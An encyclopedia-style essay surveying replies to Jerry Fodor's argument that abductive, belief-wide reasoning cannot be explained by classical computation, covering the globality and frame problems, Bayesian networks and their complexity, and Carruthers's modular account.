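# Critiques of Jerry Fodor's pessimism about computational cognition

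## Fodor's argument that abduction cannot be computed

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher whom Rey (2018), in a memorial essay, called the most important philosopher of psychology of his generation. He helped to found the theory that thinking is a form of computation, and was also one of its most persistent critics. He thought the theory explained some mental processes very well but would probably fail to explain the thinking most characteristic of human beings.

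Fodor's main example of such thinking was abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, given everything else one believes. Suppose a woman finds a damp patch on her bedroom ceiling and concludes that her upstairs neighbour's aquarium is leaking. The patch doesn't prove this, but she thinks a leaking aquarium explains it better than the alternatives do. That judgement depends on a great deal else that she believes about the weather, the plumbing and the neighbour. Scientists choose between theories in much the same way. Fodor doubted that computation, as anyone currently understands it, could produce this sort of inference.

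### Thinking as computation

The classical computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of sentence-like mental symbols according to their form. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, explains "form" with school arithmetic. A child doing long multiplication follows rules about where to write each digit and when to carry one. These rules mention only the numerals, not the numbers they stand for, but the result is still correct when read as a number. The child would need a different procedure for Roman numerals, even though the numbers would be the same.

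Given one sentence of the form "A" and another of the form "if A then B", a machine can use a rule of logic to write down "B" without understanding any of them, and if the first two are true, so is the third. This was the great attraction of the computational theory of mind, because when one belief causes another, it usually does so in a way that makes sense given what the two beliefs mean. Without formal rules, a psychologist might have to suppose an inner reader who grasps the meanings, and would then have to explain how that reader thinks.

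Fodor's contribution was the language of thought, a system of mental words that combine into mental sentences. In the standard illustration, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts use the same mental words in a different order. Fodor never gave up the language of thought. His complaint was about mental processes, the steps that lead from one thought to the next.

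Fodor's argument starts from the classical theory's requirement that a model of the mind work on symbols by way of their form. Nobody who holds the theory thinks the mind is exactly a Turing machine, the imaginary device Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A classical model can have a finite memory, many processors running in parallel, and steps that involve chance.

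### Modules and central cognition

Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* divides the mind into two kinds of system. The first kind is the module, a specialised system that does a job such as analysing visual shape or working out the grammar of a heard sentence. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module can use its database and current sensory input, but it has no access to at least some of what the rest of the mind knows, a restriction Fodor called informational encapsulation.

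Fodor's shortest argument that perception is partly insulated from belief was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. Measuring the lines or wanting the illusion to go away doesn't remove it, so at least some of what a person believes has no effect on how the lines look. Fodor thought this arrangement made good biological sense because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

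The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a module in Fodor's sense, including speed, operation that a person cannot switch off, a restricted subject matter and a fixed place in the brain. Fodor treated encapsulation as essential and expected the other features to usually accompany it. Later authors use "module" much more loosely, which matters when they claim that the whole mind consists of modules.

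Fodor called the remaining, unencapsulated processes central cognition. They settle what to believe and what to do. They are slow and largely voluntary, and they can combine information from seemingly unrelated subjects. Psychologists knew little about these processes directly, so Fodor modelled them on science, where people settle their beliefs in public and on a larger scale. From this comparison, he identified two distinguishing features of central cognition.

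Central cognition is isotropic, meaning that any belief may bear on any other. The woman with the damp ceiling might work out the cause by remembering that it hasn't rained for a week, or that her neighbour asked her last month what tropical fish eat, which suggests an aquarium. She can use the neighbour's question even though no list of relevant facts drawn up beforehand would have included it.

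Central cognition is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that we test beliefs against evidence as a body, not one by one. Whether a belief is worth accepting depends partly on properties of the whole belief system. A burst pipe would explain the damp patch just as well as a leaking aquarium. But if a plumber replaced all the pipes last week and tested them in front of her, she could accept the burst pipe only by revising what she believes about the plumber, the test and perhaps her own memory. The burst pipe is therefore a poor hypothesis, and she could not discover that by inspecting the hypothesis alone.

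### The argument in four steps

Fodor returned to these ideas in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The title is a reply to Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, which combined the computational theory with a largely modular picture of the mind and a Darwinian account of its origins. Fodor admired much of Pinker's book but could not understand its optimism. His argument against it has four steps.

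The first step in Fodor's argument is that computation responds only to local properties of symbols. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, quotes Fodor's comparison with spelling. A word's spelling depends on its letters and their order, not on the words around it. Similarly, the form of a mental sentence consists of its parts and their arrangement, so a process that works on form can respond only to these.

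The second step of the argument is that abduction responds to global properties, features a belief seems to have only relative to a whole set of beliefs. Fodor's favourite case was simplicity. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, quote his example of someone who believes that there will be no wind tomorrow. This belief badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The mental sentence has the same parts in the same order in both cases, so how much it complicates a plan doesn't appear to depend on its form. Yet people do notice such complications, and they prefer simpler plans and theories. Fodor made a similar point about conservatism, the tendency to keep one's beliefs unless there is a reason to change them.

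Ludwig and Schneider explain that the classical theory can't let the form of a mental sentence change with its surroundings, because psychological laws are supposed to cover the same thought in different people and different trains of reasoning. If the sentence about the wind became a new symbol whenever it joined a new plan, the sailor and the driver would no longer share a belief, and there would be no law about what people with that belief tend to do.

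Third, Fodor concludes that if abduction depends on global properties and classical computation has access only to local ones, then abduction is not classical computation. The computational theory may then have to be abandoned as an account of that part of the mind. It could still be true of modules, and Fodor thought the success of research on perception and language was a sign that it was.

The fourth step is that nobody knows what should replace Turing's notion of computation. Fodor (2005), in *What We Still Don't Know About Cognition*, wrote that "quite possibly we need a new notion of computation". He suggested that it might differ from Turing's as much as Turing's differed from associationism, the older doctrine that one idea leads to another because the two have often occurred together. The obvious candidate at the time was the connectionist network, a web of simple units that pass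 signals along links of varying strength. *A defining light in the darkness of the mind*, a Times Higher Education review of the 2000 book, quotes Fodor calling such networks "simply hopeless".

### Globality and relevance

Ludwig and Schneider call the difficulty in these steps the globality problem. If this objection in principle is sound, a faster machine or a better program would not help, because the problem is what the form of a symbol can determine. Whether it is sound depends on its premises, above all on how a local process might register a global property.

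Fodor also raised a second, practical difficulty, which readers easily confuse with the first. The relevance problem is that a mind with very many beliefs has to find the few that matter to a question, and it can't examine them all. The problem comes from isotropy, because if any belief might bear on any other, a search can't safely skip any part of memory. Checking every belief takes longer the more one knows. Checking every combination of beliefs is far worse, because each added belief doubles the number of combinations.

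In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story that has become the usual way to introduce the problem. A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

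The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then build a third robot, R2D1, with a method for marking each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 never moves, because it is still adding to its list of thousands of irrelevant implications when time runs out. The method saves no time because the robot has to consider each implication before rejecting it.

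It is hard to give a robot rules about what is relevant, because relevance depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, the important result is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the important result is that the shelf is now bare. To apply the right rules, the robot would first have to recognise the situation, which again means picking out the features that matter. Fodor called the general predicament "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

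To show that the relevance problem is serious, Fodor relied largely on the past failures of computational modelling, which he thought had produced almost no insight into higher mental processes in forty or fifty years. The AI programs he had in mind did well at chess and in small artificial worlds, where a programmer could fix the relevant facts in advance. For everyday situations, researchers had given their programs "scripts" and "frames", which are stored outlines of what normally happens, and special-purpose heuristics, which are shortcut procedures that use little information. In 1985 Fodor dismissed all of these as "jumped-up habits". An argument from past failure is weaker than an argument in principle, because a working system would be enough to answer it.

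The globality problem and the relevance problem can each occur without the other. A mind with only ten beliefs could check all of them each time it made a decision, so it would have no relevance problem. It would still have the globality problem, because the simplicity of each belief would depend on the other nine. A computer that could measure the simplicity of any set of beliefs it was given would have overcome the globality problem, but if it stored a hundred million beliefs, it would still need a way to choose which ones to put in the set. A reply to Fodor may therefore solve one problem without solving the other. Critics who argue that local steps can add up to a global assessment are addressing globality, while those who appeal to heuristics or efficient search are addressing relevance.

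Philosophers often call the relevance problem the "frame problem". John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced that name in 1969 for a narrower puzzle in logic-based AI, which was how to state in formal logic what an action leaves unchanged without a separate axiom for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. One such axiom would state that painting a box doesn't move it. Logicians have largely solved that puzzle, mostly with rules that treat things as unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

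### How pessimistic Fodor was

Fodor was pessimistic about cognitive science and its present tools, but he still thought the mind was physical. Rey describes his views on psychology as anti-reductionist but physicalist. Fodor denied that psychology reduces to a more basic science, but he did not infer that minds contain some further ingredient. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he took mental representations to be physically realised in the brain. *Fodor's riddle of abduction* (2009) presents his difficulty as a question about how abductive reasoning can be "physical, feasible, and reliable", which is a problem only for someone who expects the reasoning to be physical. A dualist, who holds that the mind is not physical, avoids the problem only by leaving thinking unexplained.

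In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor still called the computational theory by far the best theory of cognition available and said there was every reason to think it "part of the truth". He added that he had never thought it was a very large part, and pointed out that he had been saying so since *The Language of Thought* in 1975.

Fodor was more guarded about the negative claim in 2000 than in 1983. In 1983 he proposed, half in jest, a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which Wilson paraphrases as the claim that the more global a mental process is, the less chance anyone has of understanding it. That comes close to saying that central cognition will always be a mystery. In his 2000 book, he allowed that somebody might eventually solve the problem, though he expected a long wait and thought that a solution would require tools that cognitive science did not yet have.

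## Whether local computation can respond to a whole belief system

The thought of a windless day complicates the sailor's plan but not the driver's, and Fodor concluded from this that a thought's form can't determine how much it complicates a plan. Ludwig and Schneider point out that this conclusion needs a further premise, which they think is false. Fodor assumed that if a thought's power to complicate plans depended on its form, the thought would have to add the same amount of complexity, a "constant increment", to every plan. A thought obviously adds more to some plans than to others, so if the premise were true, its form couldn't explain its effect on them.

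### Constant contributions and varying effects

Ludwig and Schneider object that a thing can contribute the same to two systems and still affect them differently. A gram of mass added to the Moon barely changes its size, but the same gram added to a star on the brink of collapse may make an enormous difference. The effects differ because the Moon and the star differ.

The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow could work in the same way. Suppose the sailing plan includes the sentence "there will be wind tomorrow" and the driving plan doesn't. A simple program that compared each new belief with the sentences in a plan would find a contradiction in the sailing plan but not in the driving plan, using only the form of the sentences. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, found Fodor's example unconvincing for much this reason. He wrote that even the stupidest reasoning system would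 test for wind before sailing and not before driving. This is a fair reply to the globality problem, but it works only because a programmer has already included the sentence about wind in the sailing plan. A system that had to discover that wind matters to sailing would still face the relevance problem.

Fodor himself had distinguished a contribution from its result. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text makes the total number of words even if it was odd, and odd if it was even, but Fodor said that the sentence contributes the same three words each time. He denied that simplicity works like this, because a thought doesn't contribute the same degree of complexity to every theory. But the added complexity is the result, like the change from odd to even. Fodor gave no reason to think that what the thought contributes must itself be a degree of complexity.

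Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating because Fodor's own definition contradicts its main premise. He defined the simplicity of a belief as "whatever determines for any given theory that you add it to" how much the belief complicates that theory. A property that fixes the outcome for every theory can't vary from one theory to the next. Fodor also insisted that the same belief may complicate some theories greatly and others hardly at all. So a property that stays the same can have effects that depend on the theory, contrary to the premise.

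Ludwig and Schneider also built a better version of Fodor's argument, since their objection might seem to exploit only careless wording. This version assumes that a belief makes a theory more complex only by being complex itself, in the same sense, and that these complexities add up as weights do. They reply with an example in which shapes with more sides count as more complex. A square that fills the notch in a six-sided L-shape reduces the number of sides to four, while the same square sticking out from another figure increases the number. The square has four sides in both cases, so complexities of the same kind need not add up.

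None of this proves the classical computational theory of mind. Ludwig and Schneider leave it as an empirical question whether each belief has a fixed property that accounts for its varying effects, and whether that property is a matter of form. They expect to find a fixed property because science has so far not needed basic laws about the relations a thing happens to stand in. For example, Kepler's laws mention planets, but physicists later explained them using laws that don't. This reason for optimism is weaker than their case against Fodor's premise. They removed an obstacle to computing global properties but did not describe a computation that would do so.

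Wilson questions whether thinking is global in the sense Fodor needs. People may be conservative about their beliefs, and conservatism is a tendency of the whole set. That doesn't mean any mental process examines the whole set, because a process need not share the features of what it produces. Many small revisions, each made for its own reasons, could produce this overall tendency.

White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, uses logic to defend computation. He traces Fodor's worry about global effects to the fact that everyday reasoning is non-monotonic: new information can cancel a conclusion already drawn. He thinks the mainstream logical approach to the frame problem is probably open to Fodor's criticism. But he argues that McCain and Turner's alternative system escapes it once suitably reformulated, so Fodor's argument depends on assumptions about logical form that don't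 hold for some non-monotonic theories.

### Pinker's networks and Fodor's answer

Pinker mainly objected that Fodor had tied computation too closely to the Turing machine. Samuels notes that classical models, unlike Turing machines, nearly always assume an addressable memory, from which a process can fetch an item without running through everything before it. Pinker also pointed out that simple machine operations can support software with a much wider reach. A search engine, for example, can index the words and links on web pages, then use the index to estimate which page on the whole web is most relevant to a query.

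A parallel machine may still respond only to the form of each symbol, so a different architecture doesn't by itself answer Fodor's objection. Pinker's better evidence is the constraint satisfaction network. Each node stands for a proposition and has a number for how likely that proposition is to be true. Linked nodes raise each other's numbers if their propositions are compatible and lower them if they are incompatible. The evidence fixes some numbers at the start, and the nodes adjust one another until the numbers stop changing.

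Pinker illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see as facing either of two ways. In a network that interprets the drawing, each node stands for an interpretation of one small part, such as one corner being nearer than another. The nodes respond only to their neighbours, but the network settles on a consistent three-dimensional cube. Pinker compared it to a soap film, which takes the shape with the least area because neighbouring molecules pull on one another.

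If the nodes in the network are beliefs, local adjustments can similarly make the whole set simpler or more consistent. This directly answers the globality problem, but it answers the relevance problem only in part, because the links already encode which propositions bear on which. Pinker thought that innate structure, experience and deduction could set the links.

Fodor objected that connectionist networks represent the logical structure of thoughts badly. Pinker agreed about the networks most popular with psychologists, but he cited constraint networks built from symbols, as well as hybrids of the two kinds, and said that Fodor had not shown these to be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Pinker as granting that Turing-style models may have to be abandoned but disputing Fodor's claim that nobody knows what could replace them.

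Fodor had also considered a computation that processes a whole theory at once. The theory's simplicity would then depend on the form of one enormous symbol, so no global property would remain. According to Pinker, Fodor replied that such a computer would have to process an implausibly large database at once, perhaps everything the system knows. This objection concerns feasibility, so it leads back to the relevance problem.

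In his reply to Pinker, also from 2005, Fodor described his book as the diagnosis of "a pattern of failures". Ludwig and Schneider quote this reply and answer that the globality argument is still a deduction from premises that Fodor presents as obvious. If so, the argument succeeds only if those premises are true, however many computational models have failed.

Fodor and Pinker also disagreed about how good people are at abduction. Many of Fodor's examples come from the history of science, where thousands of people work for centuries and correct one another's mistakes. Pinker doubted that one person reasoning for a few seconds does anything comparable. Fodor had anticipated this objection, arguing that the structure of human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker called this reply a non sequitur because he was comparing a single mind with a scientific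 community, not modern minds with ancient ones.

### How Bayesian models handle simplicity and relevance

Bayesian models show exactly how one belief's effect can depend on the others. They treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is new evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. P(H | E) is the revised probability of the hypothesis.

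A modeller can build a preference for simplicity into the priors, for example by halving a hypothesis's prior for every extra symbol needed to state it. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the shorter one is then more probable. But the length of a hypothesis depends on the vocabulary, so whoever chooses the vocabulary partly decides what counts as simple.

The likelihoods can also favour a simpler or more specific hypothesis. Samuels describes a model by Xu and Tenenbaum of how a child learns the word "dog" from a few examples, such as a Chihuahua, a Shetland sheepdog and a boxer. All three are also animals, but the child doesn't conclude that "dog" means "animal". To see why, suppose the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word covers, and there are ten times as many animals as dogs. Each example is then ten times more probable if the word means "dog" than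 if it means "animal". After three examples the likelihoods favour "dog" by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1. The general rule, known as the size principle, is to prefer the smallest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Relevance has an equally exact definition. Evidence E is relevant to hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if learning E changes the probability of H, that is, if P(H | E, K) differs from P(H | K). Whether it does depends on K, which is the kind of dependence on other beliefs that Fodor emphasised.

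Suppose that it rained last night with probability 0.2 and that a sprinkler ran with probability 0.3, independently of the rain. The grass is wet if and only if at least one of these things happened. There are four possibilities:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wet | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Yes | No | Wet | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| No | Yes | Wet | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
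| No | No | Dry | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

Someone who sees that the grass is wet can rule out the last row. The remaining rows add up to 0.44, and rain accounts for 0.20 of that, so the probability of rain is 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45. If she then learns that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20. The sprinkler explains the wet grass, so the wet grass no longer gives her a reason to suspect rain.

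If she hasn't looked at the grass, the news about the sprinkler leaves the probability of rain at 0.20. The same sentence, "the sprinkler ran", therefore lowers the probability of rain in one belief system and has no effect on it in the other. Its form is the same in both, as with the thought about the wind, and so is the rule for using it.

A Bayesian network stores this information as a graph, with arrows from rain and from the sprinkler to the wet grass. Each variable needs only a small table showing how it depends on its direct causes. In a network without loops, variables can pass numbers to their neighbours until each has the correct probability given all the evidence in the network, even though every step is local.

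Distant beliefs can still affect one another in a sparse network, through the beliefs that lie between them. Pinker gives the example of a discovery about radioactive decay that changes how we define art through four or five links. The discovery changes the estimated dates of cave paintings, which change estimates of how old art is, which bear on whether art is universal among humans.

Wilson cites Bayesian networks as systems that solve "global" problems by standard computational means, though in specific contexts. Samuels notes that most Bayesian research in psychology specifies the ideal answer to a problem but not the steps by which the mind reaches it. Some models go further by combining sentence-like structures with sampling methods from computer science, and Samuels counts these as partly classical. The Bayesian reply is therefore a strong objection to the claim that no local process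 could respond to global properties, but weaker evidence that human minds work this way.

### The cost of Bayesian inference

The four possibilities in the sprinkler example are easy to list, but thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. Network methods avoid listing them all when the graph has a convenient shape, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. This means that a tractable method for it would also provide one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

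The reason is that a Bayesian network can contain a logical puzzle. A network can have many variables that are each true with probability one half, and a final variable that is true exactly when the others satisfy a complicated formula. The final variable then has a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that always computed this probability quickly would therefore also quickly determine whether such a formula has a solution, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

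Supposing that people only approximate the right probabilities doesn't by itself remove the difficulty, because Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them within a fixed margin of error is also NP-hard in general. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that, to make a theory of approximate Bayesian inference in the mind tractable, a modeller also has to say what makes the problems people face easier than the general case.

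These proofs concern the hardest cases. Inference is quick in networks without loops and often manageable in networks with few of them, and most of what people reason about may have that structure. The proofs also concern how long a computation takes, not whether form can determine its result, so they don't revive the globality problem. But they do show that a Bayesian who has answered Fodor's objection in principle must still explain how inference could be fast enough in practice.

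### Choosing what to include

The sprinkler example had only three variables because someone had left everything else out. A real gardener also knows about dew, burst hoses, dogs and the neighbour's children. Something has to determine which of these to consider before she can use Bayes' rule.

Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman address this difficulty for causal knowledge in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (2015). They suppose that a person's knowledge forms one very large graph of causes and effects, the "full model", and that she consults a smaller "submodel" for any particular question. The best submodel is the one that best balances accurate predictions against the computation needed to make them. The approach is called resource-rational because, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, it includes the resources used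 in thinking in what a rational agent tries to minimise.

Icard and Goodman worked through examples with Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes over time and can be inferred only from noisy signs, as when someone judges the weather by whether passers-by carry umbrellas. According to *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017), one of their examples has an infinite relevant submodel. A reasoner who tried to collect everything relevant before simplifying it would never finish, so she has to be able to use only part of what is relevant.

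They also showed that their framework can account for some experimental findings on "alternative neglect", the tendency to overlook other possible causes. People do this more when they predict an effect from a cause than when they infer a cause from its effect. The sprinkler example suggests why that could be sensible. A model without the sprinkler still gives the right probability that the grass will be wet after rain. But when the model is used to infer whether wet grass means that it rained, leaving out the sprinkler raises the probability of rain from 0.45 to 1.

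A variable can be relevant and still not be worth examining. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) considers an agent who can make a limited number of unreliable tests before judging whether "A or B" is true. A and B are equally relevant, but the best strategy may be to use every test on one and ignore the other. This makes the relevance problem somewhat easier than Fodor's description suggests, because a rational thinker need not find every belief that matters.

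She still has to choose a submodel, though, and choosing also takes computation. Measuring how much accuracy a submodel loses seems to require comparing it with the full model, which took too much computation to consult. Icard and Goodman define a good choice, but their definition doesn't provide a procedure for making one. *The Causal Frame Problem* takes up the search for a procedure and quotes Fodor's 1987 remark that the frame problem "goes as deep as the analysis of rationality".

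A further difficulty is where the full model comes from. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that the choice of variables is circular, because an analyst needs some idea of what could matter before deciding what does, and that idea is part of what the analysis was meant to supply. On this view, analysts can find new relevant factors only from outside the model, through exploration or another person's point of view. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to several models with different variables, but would still need a source for the list of models.

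Other recent work treats the problem as open. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that people agree remarkably well about which of several events was the most important cause of an outcome, but still asks what leads them to single out some causes and not others. *Realize What Matters* (2026) draws on a psychological theory in which relevance depends on the task and emerges as a person interacts with her surroundings. It uses that theory to develop principles for organising large amounts of information so that computers can reason with it. If the theory is right, the gardener doesn't need a complete list of possible causes before starting. She can check the hose, find it dry, and use that to decide where to look next.

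## Carruthers on modules and heuristics

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that all human reasoning uses only a little of what the reasoner knows. He agreed with Fodor that a mental process has to be encapsulated to be tractable. Fodor thought that central cognition was not encapsulated, and inferred that it is beyond the reach of present computational psychology. Carruthers instead concluded that central cognition probably consists of encapsulated modules too. This is a version of massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists wholly or mostly of modules. In *On Fodor's Problem* (2003), Carruthers sketched how such a mind could work and called Fodor's pessimism "highly premature".

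### Why science is a poor model of thinking

Fodor's evidence that any belief may bear on any other came mostly from the history of science. Carruthers gives an example in *Moderately Massive Modularity* (2003). Soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the physicist William Thomson objected that there had not been enough time for evolution by small steps. He thought the early Earth would have been too hot for life, judging by how fast the Sun was cooling. A belief about the Sun therefore counted against a theory about animals, and physicists saw the mistake only after they learned about radioactivity.

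Carruthers accepts such cases but, like Pinker, denies that they show what one person can do alone. Darwin didn't have to think of the Sun's temperature himself, because a physicist did. Scientists also keep written records, whereas in ordinary thinking people often write nothing down.

Fodor raised this objection himself in his 2000 book and answered that human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically in the past few hundred years. Carruthers replies that it didn't need to change, because the same innate mind can do more once it has books, diagrams and critics.

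If Carruthers is right, people don't survey all their beliefs in a few seconds, so a theory of thinking doesn't have to explain how they could. It still has to explain how a woman with a damp ceiling can remember her neighbour's question about tropical fish without help from colleagues or a library. Carruthers claims only that the contrast between individual thinking and science makes the problem "a bit more tractable".

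### How modules could produce new thoughts

In 2003 Carruthers counted a module as encapsulated if it could draw on only a limited database while it worked, even if it could accept any thought as input. He defended this idea against an example from Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, in which Max's confederate says that he withdrew money from their London bank today. Anything from a public holiday to a power cut could show that he is lying, so a module for understanding other minds would seem to need access to everything Max knows.

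Carruthers replies that the module needs only a couple of general principles. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and people usually know whether they have just done something notable. The module can therefore reduce the problem to whether the man withdrew the money, and pass that question to other systems. One of them returns the information that the banks were closed, and the module infers that he is lying. The module itself does little work, but some other system still has to find the fact about the banks among everything else Max knows.

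*On Fodor's Problem* divides flexible thinking into three abilities: combining ideas from different subjects, coming up with new ideas, and deciding which of them to believe. Carruthers attributes the first to language. For example, a module that represents the shape of a room might produce the thought "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left", while another that represents the properties of objects might produce "The toy is by the blue wall". The language module can add "blue" to the first thought to make "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left", which neither of the other modules could have produced alone.

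Carruthers's main evidence was a 1999 experiment by Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson, who disoriented adults in a small rectangular room and had them look for a hidden object. Adults normally combined the room's shape with the colour of a wall. They failed to do this while repeating speech they heard, but could do it while copying a rhythm. However, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe reported in 2008 that people repeating speech could use the coloured wall if they had explicit instructions or a larger room. Language may therefore help people combine the two kinds of information without being necessary.

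Carruthers thinks that new ideas come from a "supposer", which generates sentences by following similarities, analogies and past associations. A banana is shaped a little like a telephone handset, and this may be enough to make a child think "The banana is a telephone". She remembers that people use telephones to call Grandma, and starts a pretend conversation. He also thinks that children's pretend play evolved as practice for adult creativity.

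Inner speech then carries the new sentence back to the modules. When a person says a sentence silently to herself, she hears it in her imagination, and her language module processes it much as if someone else had said it. The other modules receive its meaning and draw conclusions, which can go into further sentences. The woman with the damp ceiling might suppose that the aquarium is leaking, say so to herself, and infer from her everyday knowledge of physics that the water would run down through the floor.

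She still has to decide whether to believe it, which is the abductive part. Carruthers suggests that people do this with habits that first evolved for judging what others tell them. Children under four already reject claims that conflict with what they know, such as "Fish live in trees", though they accept them in a story. Listeners also tend to choose the interpretation of a remark that takes the least effort and yields the most information. Applied to inner speech, these habits would lead people to favour explanations that are simple, informative and consistent with their other beliefs.

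If this is right, a person can judge a hypothesis by how hard she is working and how much she is learning, without measuring how simple it makes her whole belief system. A local process could register both. But ease of processing is a doubtful guide to the kind of simplicity that matters for explanation. For example, someone who grew up with ghost stories may find a ghost easier to imagine than an electrical fault, even if the fault is the simpler explanation.

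### Checking a claim against memory

Someone who hears "Buffaloes are dangerous" can't compare the claim with every belief she has. Carruthers suggests that she searches her memory by concept, checking her beliefs about buffaloes and her beliefs about harmless things for any that directly conflict with the claim. She can ignore her beliefs about unrelated topics, such as Paris or long division.

The method has more trouble with a relevant belief that shares no concept with the sentence. Suppose she remembers staying in a village where small children brought the herd home every evening. This memory doesn't include the concepts of buffaloes or danger. But if the herd consisted of buffaloes, the memory is good evidence against the claim, because parents rarely give small children dangerous work.

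Carruthers has a partial answer to such cases. The sentence also goes to the modules, and the conclusions they draw can prompt further searches. One module might infer that parents keep their children away from buffaloes, and a search for beliefs about parents and children could then retrieve the ones about the village. But the sentence has many other consequences, about fences, guns and hospital bills, each of which could start another search. If every search result led to a hundred more, the third round would bring up a million beliefs. She would have to follow only the promising conclusions, and picking those out raises the relevance problem again.

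Carruthers thinks his procedure looks tractable, but he admits that intuitions about tractability are unreliable and that he is relying on future work in AI to confirm that it is.

### From limited access to limited search

Carruthers later relaxed his definition of a module. *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva* (Carruthers, 2008), a translation of his essay "Simple Heuristics Meet Massive Modularity", distinguishes two senses of encapsulation. A process has narrow-scope encapsulation if it cannot access most of what the mind knows, which is the sense philosophers had usually attributed to Fodor. It has wide-scope encapsulation if it might use any belief but can use only a few before it finishes, much as a library might open all its rooms but let each reader borrow only three books, instead of locking most of the rooms.

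In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers describes a simple decision-making system. The system starts from the strongest current desire, such as a desire for water. It searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get water" and checks whether the action is possible here and now. If not, it looks for a way to make the action possible. If it has not succeeded after a fixed number of steps, it turns to the next strongest desire. The beliefs it searches for could be about anything, so no fixed database contains everything the system might use, but it uses very little on any one occasion. Carruthers notes that human practical reasoning is much richer than this system.

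A tractable process has to be frugal both in the information it uses and in the work it does on that information, because a process that consults few beliefs can still do too much with them. Carruthers borrows an illustration from Christopher Cherniak. One way to check whether 138 beliefs are consistent is to write out a truth table, with a line for every combination of true and false. That takes 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A machine that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished after twenty billion years.

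The wider sense of encapsulation is the strongest part of Carruthers's reply to Fodor. Isotropy means any belief might be relevant, but it doesn't require a thinker to examine them all. Carruthers accepts that this point also undermines the traditional argument for massive modularity, since a process can be tractable without a restricted database.

### Stopping when an interpretation is good enough

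The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson had already proposed a heuristic that limits search in this way. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), they define information as more relevant the more it improves a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. "You have won $500" is more relevant to someone with a lottery ticket than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because she learns more from it. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that includes a puzzle about square roots, because it is easier to process. On the Bayesian definition, which leaves out effort, the plain sentence and the puzzle version would be equally relevant.

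A listener can't work out every possible meaning of a remark and then choose the most relevant, so she starts with the one that comes to mind most easily, draws some conclusions from it, and stops if they are relevant enough. Otherwise she tries the next. Suppose the neighbour rings the woman with the damp ceiling and says, "The tank has gone." They have been talking about fish, so she thinks of the aquarium first. A burst aquarium would explain the damp patch, so she stops there without considering other meanings of "tank", such as a military vehicle.

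Sperber and Wilson apply the same idea to thinking in general. Someone planning dinner for Granny chooses osso buco because she likes Italian food, without recalling her complaint that good veal is hard to find. People only ever use some of the relevant evidence. To answer Fodor's question about when to stop thinking, they propose that several lines of thought compete for mental resources, which shift away from those that stop producing results and toward those that continue. They admit that such a system would abandon some ideas with "great hidden potential", but point out that people rarely make scientific discoveries.

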